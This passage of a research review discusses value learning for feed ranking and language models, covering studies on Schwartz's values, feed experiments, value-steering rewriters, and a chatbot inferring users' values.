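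The sliders also showed that people don't always want to read about the values they hold. Among the 47 people who could adjust all nineteen sliders, the average correlation between a person's slider settings and their questionnaire scores was only 0.39. Someone who cares a lot about safety may not want to read about burglaries every morning. A learner that copied questionnaire scores into a feed would often misjudge what the person wants to read, even if the scores described their values perfectly.

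Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the most strongly expressed values in the engagement feeds, whereas people in Schwartz's surveys usually rank caring for those close to them first. When users set the weights, posts about other people's welfare gained more than posts about success and power. The order of the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on average), but X's system had already selected every post in the pool, and shuffling those posts at random would also produce a correlation near zero. The researchers take the low correlation as a sign that current rankings do not reflect what users want, which seems too strong.

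### Disagreement about what a post expresses

Ranking by values requires someone to decide which values a post expresses, and people disagree about this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.20, even though the raters had passed a training exercise. This measure understates agreement on posts that express hardly any values, so actual agreement is probably higher.

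GPT-4o agreed with individual people even less, at 0.165. Training it on posts that people agreed about raised its agreement to 0.29, and adjusting its predictions to each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33. Newer models could predict the average rating more accurately, but when two people disagree about a post, a single label can't match both of them.

For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. This is a problem for the usual weighted sum, R = w·φ, which assumes φ describes a situation the same way for everyone. Two users who put the same weight on humility may need different feeds because they see humility in different posts.

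Nineteen values may also be too few for this purpose. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines 78 values from six frameworks, including some specific to social media, such as humour. In an experiment with 257 people, those given all 78 values could state what they wanted more precisely than those limited to a single framework. This supports using broad lists to let people express what they want. It is weaker evidence of how many basic motives people have, because anyone can describe a feed more precisely with more words to choose from.

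Some wishes do not fit this kind of list. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their feeds as a whole, for example by whether the feeds contained a balance of perspectives. A system that scores posts separately cannot represent a wish for balance, however many values it uses to score them.

### Field experiments from 2026

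The re-ranking experiments lasted a single session, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed people's feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension assigned 9,386 users either to the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from reliable sources.

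Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between political parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X, so X's own ranking was not the best available for these users even if the goal is to increase time spent. Overall, users reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms (by 0.04 standard deviations), mostly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that demoted outrage had no significant effect on experience. This partly supports Brady's expectation that such changes need not drive people away, but it does not support the hope that users would enjoy their feeds more.

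Stray and colleagues chose the rankings for their likely social benefits, without asking each user what they valued. Their results therefore concern what happens when designers promote certain values, not whether a system has inferred a user's own.

Another experiment showed a problem with learning from behaviour over time, which is that the feed can change the behaviour it learns from. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Switching away from it had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) partly explains this: people who saw the algorithmic feed began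 following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological one.

In these cases, the ranking system had helped produce the new follows, even though following an account looks like a deliberate statement of interest. A value learner that treated them as independent evidence would be partly learning from its own earlier choices. The Twitter audit has the same problem, as the paper acknowledges, because the engagement ranking had already influenced whom people followed and therefore what appeared in the chronological feed.

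### Whether feeds can decide between the theories

These experiments are strong evidence against the theory that people want whatever they pay attention to, at least for political posts. They help much less in deciding whether human motivation consists of a few evolved drives or a long list of values. People's ability to recognise a feed sorted by caring does not show that caring is a basic value, since they could also recognise a feed sorted by how often its posts mention dogs.

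Suppose a woman argues with insulting political posts every evening but says in a survey that she wants to see fewer of them. A pluralist could say that her answer expresses her values and that the arguments are lapses. Simler and Hanson could say that she enjoys winning status in front of her allies and that her answer is a flattering story she tells about herself. Both accounts predict the gap the audit found between what people engage with and what they say they want.

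A choice about her future feed would be better evidence of what she wants than her replies or her survey answer. She could be given a private filter that removes the insults and that she can turn off with one click. If she had given her survey answer only to flatter herself, she would have little reason to keep the filter on. Leaving it on for months would suggest that she wants fewer insults, especially if she still replied to the few that got through. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders offer this kind of choice, but they would have to be available for much longer than one session.

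## Language models trained on a list of values

Scores like the ones Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to rank posts can also help train a language model. Developers score each of the model's replies on the values it expresses, then train the model toward the set of scores they want. The approach goes back to *Value FULCRA* (2023), a dataset that pairs replies from language models with ten numbers (each −1, 0 or 1), one for each of Schwartz's original values.

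### Training a model to rewrite replies

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the model that answers questions unchanged and train a second, smaller model to rewrite its answers. They started with a dataset in which people had compared replies from language models and explained their preferences. A language model then scored both replies on each of the ten values, from −1 (strongly opposes it) to 1 (strongly promotes it), in steps of 0.5. It had to accept the person's explanation as true, so a reply picked for being safer had to score high on security. Chen and colleagues discarded the 15% of samples with the least consistent scores, along with pairs that barely differed, which left 45,442 examples.

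This method assumes that people report their motives accurately. Someone who picked a reply because it was more flattering may have written that it was clearer, and the labels would then record the wrong reason.

The trained system works in four steps:

1. A detector estimates which values the original reply expresses.
2. A translator turns an instruction, such as "make this more cautious", into a change in those values.
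3. The system adds the change to the original scores and cuts off anything below −1 or above 1. The result is the target.
4. The rewriter produces a new reply that should match the target and keep the facts.

To train the rewriter, Chen and colleagues have it write several versions of each reply. They score every version and adjust the rewriter so that versions with above-average scores become more likely. The score is:

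reward = cos(v, t) + 1 + consistency

Here v is the new reply's values and t is the target. The cosine is 1 when v and t point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Consistency measures whether the old and new replies imply each other.

Suppose a reply about planning the week scores 0.5 on self-direction and 0 on everything else, and the user asks for a version that puts more weight on security. The target is 0.5 on self-direction and 1 on security. If the rewriter changes nothing, the cosine is 0.45 and consistency is 1, for a reward of 2.45. A version that matches the target but drops to 0.4 on consistency gets 2.40, so the reward discourages changing the facts to match the target. However, a version with 0.25 on self-direction and 0.5 on security also has a cosine of 1, because the cosine depends on the balance between values but not their strength. A user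 who asked for a strong emphasis on security could therefore get a mild one.

Training improved the match with the target only slightly. The rewriter's average cosine rose from 0.67 to 0.71, while GPT-4o scored between 0.71 and 0.75 with only a prompt. Consistency improved much more, from 0.23 to 0.87. The best prompted model reached 0.84, and the models that matched the values most closely did much worse. In one example, GPT-4o scored 0.03 for consistency because it added unrelated points about collective well-being and sustainable practices to advice about prioritising tasks.

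VISA is therefore good evidence that a small model can change the emphasis of a reply without losing its content. It is weaker evidence that the new reply expresses the values a user had in mind, because the detector learned from another model's labels. Epstein and colleagues found that people agree only weakly about which values a post expresses, and models disagree too. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate the same texts, and the ratings switched between support and opposition for 48% of them. The figure fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against each other instead.

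### Side effects on other values

A company that trains a travel assistant to care more about security would want to know whether the assistant also stops suggesting climbing holidays. Chen and Shen (2026), in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*, measured such side effects in four models. (Chen, Yang and colleagues use the same phrase for the damage that training on values does to knowledge, and vice versa.) Chen and Shen built 29,568 scenarios with actions that express or suppress a value, and had the models rate the actions on a five-point scale. They then added a few examples to the prompt to strengthen security or to weaken power, stimulation or hedonism, and repeated the test.

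For each pair of values u and w, they calculated the rank correlation R between the two shifts across scenarios. A high correlation means that where one value moved a lot, the other tended to move too. They summarise all the pairs in one number:

tax = √(Σ R²) / √10

The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. They must exclude each value's correlation with itself, which alone would bring the total to 1. If the other 90 entries follow the formula, a score of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04. Most pairs of values would then have moved almost independently, which is better for the travel company than the word "tax" suggests.

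Chen and Shen argue that the shifts follow Schwartz's circle, because the values with the most side effects sit next to each other on it. Conformity, tradition and security came up most often. This is thin evidence, because three values picked at random from a circle of ten are neighbours one time in twelve, and the main argument rests on a plot without a statistical test. The measure also squares the correlations, so it cannot distinguish values that rise together from values that move in opposite directions, a difference about which Schwartz's theory makes predictions. Chen and Shen also report that some of the strongest links joined values far apart on the circle.

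In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues steered ten models, mainly with prompts that asked for answers from someone who strongly or slightly valued or rejected something. When they asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When they asked for two opposed values, the models tended to express one more and the other less. When they asked for five values at once, the strongest request dominated. For example, when they asked for strong universalism and a strong rejection of benevolence, the models mostly expressed universalism and stayed close to neutral on benevolence.

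These results fit the circle better, although Kim and colleagues chose only five pairs from each theory. But even a perfect circle in a language model would be weak evidence about people. Models are trained on text that includes descriptions of Schwartz's theory, so a model could reproduce the circle from those descriptions.

### Stated values and actual choices

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Schwartz's questionnaire and then 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Each dilemma had four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for a group of 47 Americans.

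The gap is probably real, but these figures measure it poorly. Each compares profiles of only ten values, and a correlation of 0.41 across ten points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. People also chose the same action only 69% of the time when a dilemma was repeated with its options in a different order. They may also have favored some actions as better advice, whatever value those actions represented. If the option for power in a family quarrel is to take control of everyone's money, few people will choose it, however much they value power at work.

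The models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. On average, the models' choices were also similar to those of the group of people. A value-learning system that used a language model as its prior would therefore start with a good estimate of what the average American in the sample values, but a poor estimate for nearly every individual.

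*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models in 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote often failed to match their stated values, even after they had reasoned about those values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning, which lends some support to VISA's approach.

The way a dilemma is told also affects which value a model chooses. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, made eight models choose between pairs of Schwartz's values and had them tell each dilemma in five ways. A model chose the same value all five times in only 57–69% of cases. Those rates are compatible with fairly consistent choices, since a model that picked its usual value nine times in ten would pick the same value in all five versions only 59% of the time. When Lee repeated identical questions weeks later, at least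 92% of the answers were the same, so most of the variation came from how the dilemmas were told.

Language models increasingly act as agents, using software to carry out tasks. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks that implicitly set two values against each other. For each task, they prepared two reference solutions, one for each value, and another language model scored the agent's actions against both. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules. When Dong and colleagues turned the same tasks into multiple-choice questions, four models showed quite different priorities than they had as agents.

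Security, self-direction and universalism ranked highest among the agents, and benevolence ranked near the bottom. In the questionnaire that Huang, Qin and colleagues used, benevolence ranked near the top for models, as it usually does for people. The two studies mostly tested different models, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on an assistant's answers about caring to predict how it will treat its user's family.

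The agents' values also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh out of ten in a basic harness and second in another called OpenClaw. Dong and colleagues say that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model, but their comparison does not show this. They compare shifts in single values with differences between models' averages over many values, and averages vary less. On purity alone, models' scores ranged from 3.27 to 8.40.

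Developers can also change an agent's priorities deliberately. Dong and colleagues tried to make three agents rank five moral values in an unusual order. Prompting put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, compared with one expected from a random order. Instructions built into the harness as a "skill" put 3.7 in the right place, counting only the best harness for each agent.

### A month of conversation with a chatbot

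In those studies, researchers measured the values of models. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a model could work out its users' values, which is much closer to value learning. For about a month, twenty people (average age 23) messaged Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants talked about work, friends, video games and dinner, and sent 159 messages on average.

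A model then read each person's conversations and answered Schwartz's 57 portraits on their behalf. Its answers matched the participants' own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on the six-point scale, 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Across the nineteen values, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' own was about 0.58.

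The conversations may not account for all of this success. Most people rate caring highly and power low, so a program that predicted the typical profile for everybody would also get a positive correlation. The results would be more convincing if Yun and colleagues had compared the model with such a program.

The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, and it often assumed that people didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 but had never brought it up with Day, so the model gave it a 2. Another rated care for nature 6 and also got a 2. He had talked about meditation, which he associated with nature, but the model missed the connection. Both values were already on the list, but the model didn't account for which topics each person had had a reason to mention.

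The man who cared about national security read the model's explanation and began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. A value-learning system that asked him to confirm its conclusion would have recorded a success in both cases.

When participants compared charts of their values without knowing the source, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread several portraits, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. So when the model and the questionnaire disagree, the model is not always wrong.

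Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions in each participant's place, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. On a scale from "not like me at all" (0%) to "very much like me" (100%), participants gave an average rating of 77% to answers based on their conversations, 73% to answers based only on their nineteen questionnaire scores, and 51% to answers based on random values. This is one of the better results for Schwartz's list, since answers based on nineteen scores were rated nearly as high as answers based on a month of messages. The conversations had a clearer advantage on personal questions. However, participants judged style along with content, so they may have given high ratings to answers that sounded like them but got their priorities wrong.

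By the end, 13 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Many were impressed by the connections the model had found, but some felt exposed. One said it was as if Day had been taking notes in the background. Seventeen participants worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could use its apparent understanding to manipulate someone.

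### A list drawn from conversations

A designer could derive a list of values from data instead of starting with Schwartz's. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild* at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude then identified 3,307 values that its replies expressed and 2,483 that users stated.

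The most common values in Claude's replies were helpfulness and professionalism, each appearing in 23% of conversations. A computer grouped the thousands of value labels into five broad families: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Everything in Schwartz's theory seemed to have an equivalent among the labels, but the theory lacked equivalents for some labels, such as logical coherence, which few psychological lists include.

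The number of values found in the study is weaker evidence for long lists than it appears. Users' ten most common values include both "clarity" and "clear communication", which are hardly two irreducible values. The researchers also had to define "value", write the prompt used to find values, and edit the names of the groups by hand. So although they didn't choose a list in advance, they still made assumptions about what belonged on it.

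The source of the data matters even more. The values that users stated most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which people want when a chatbot is helping them write. To protect privacy, Huang, Durmus and colleagues counted only values that users stated outright, and more than half of the conversations contained none. A learner that took this list as a picture of human motivation would know that people want clear, efficient writing, but might never learn that one of them lights a candle for her grandmother every week.

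The list is more useful for showing how values depend on the situation. Claude's replies mentioned healthy boundaries unusually often in advice about relationships, and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Autonomy also took different forms for patients, students and teams at work. A designer could keep Schwartz's broad values and use data like this to learn what each one means in a given setting.

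### Whether broad values can settle a decision

That combination would partly answer a common criticism of Schwartz's theory. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that his values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes the surrounding area but provides jobs. One person defends it and another opposes it, both out of concern for the community. Because they appeal to the same value, a system that measured only how much each cared about other people's welfare could not tell which side either was on.

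Tzeng and Dignum still consider the theory a good starting point. Developers have tried to fill the gap by adding more concrete levels. *Value FULCRA* explains the ten values with 58 specific items, Chen and Shen's scenarios use 56, and Kim and colleagues wrote hundreds of plain-language duties, rights and values. VISA's detector processes each reply together with the question it answers, so it can identify different values in the same words depending on the question.

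These additions help when the problem is vagueness. A learner with separate entries for a clean environment and for secure jobs could represent the two neighbours' different priorities. But if the neighbours have the same priorities and disagree about how many people the pollution will make ill, a longer list doesn't help, just as it didn't help with the clerks who suspected that a lost wallet was a scam.

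### Why a good fit does not validate the list

A rewriter like VISA's could learn almost any consistent set of labels. If a developer used the twelve signs of the zodiac, it would learn to make text sound more like a Leo, and a test based on the same labels would confirm that it had succeeded. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that the labels describe human motivation correctly. Similarly, a model that fills in Schwartz's questionnaire the way people do doesn't show that human motivation is divided into his categories.

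VISA, *Value FULCRA* and Chen and Shen's study all use Schwartz's values. VALUEFLOW also covers duties, rights and moral foundations theory, which draws on evolutionary psychology. VALUEFLOW is therefore the closest of the four to an evolutionary approach, but none of them uses Panksepp's emotions or the seven social motives.

Testing predictions would be a better way to compare the lists. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data in a collection of opinion surveys to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups, then had three models use the profiles to predict each group's most likely answers. With prompts that only named the group, average accuracy was 51% for one model and 57% for the other two. With the profiles, it rose to 56% and 59%. The name-only prompts contained none of the group's answers, so the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from organising it by values.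 Researchers could test whether the organisation matters by summarising the same answers once under Schwartz's values and once under evolved motives, then checking which summary better predicts the answers they held back.
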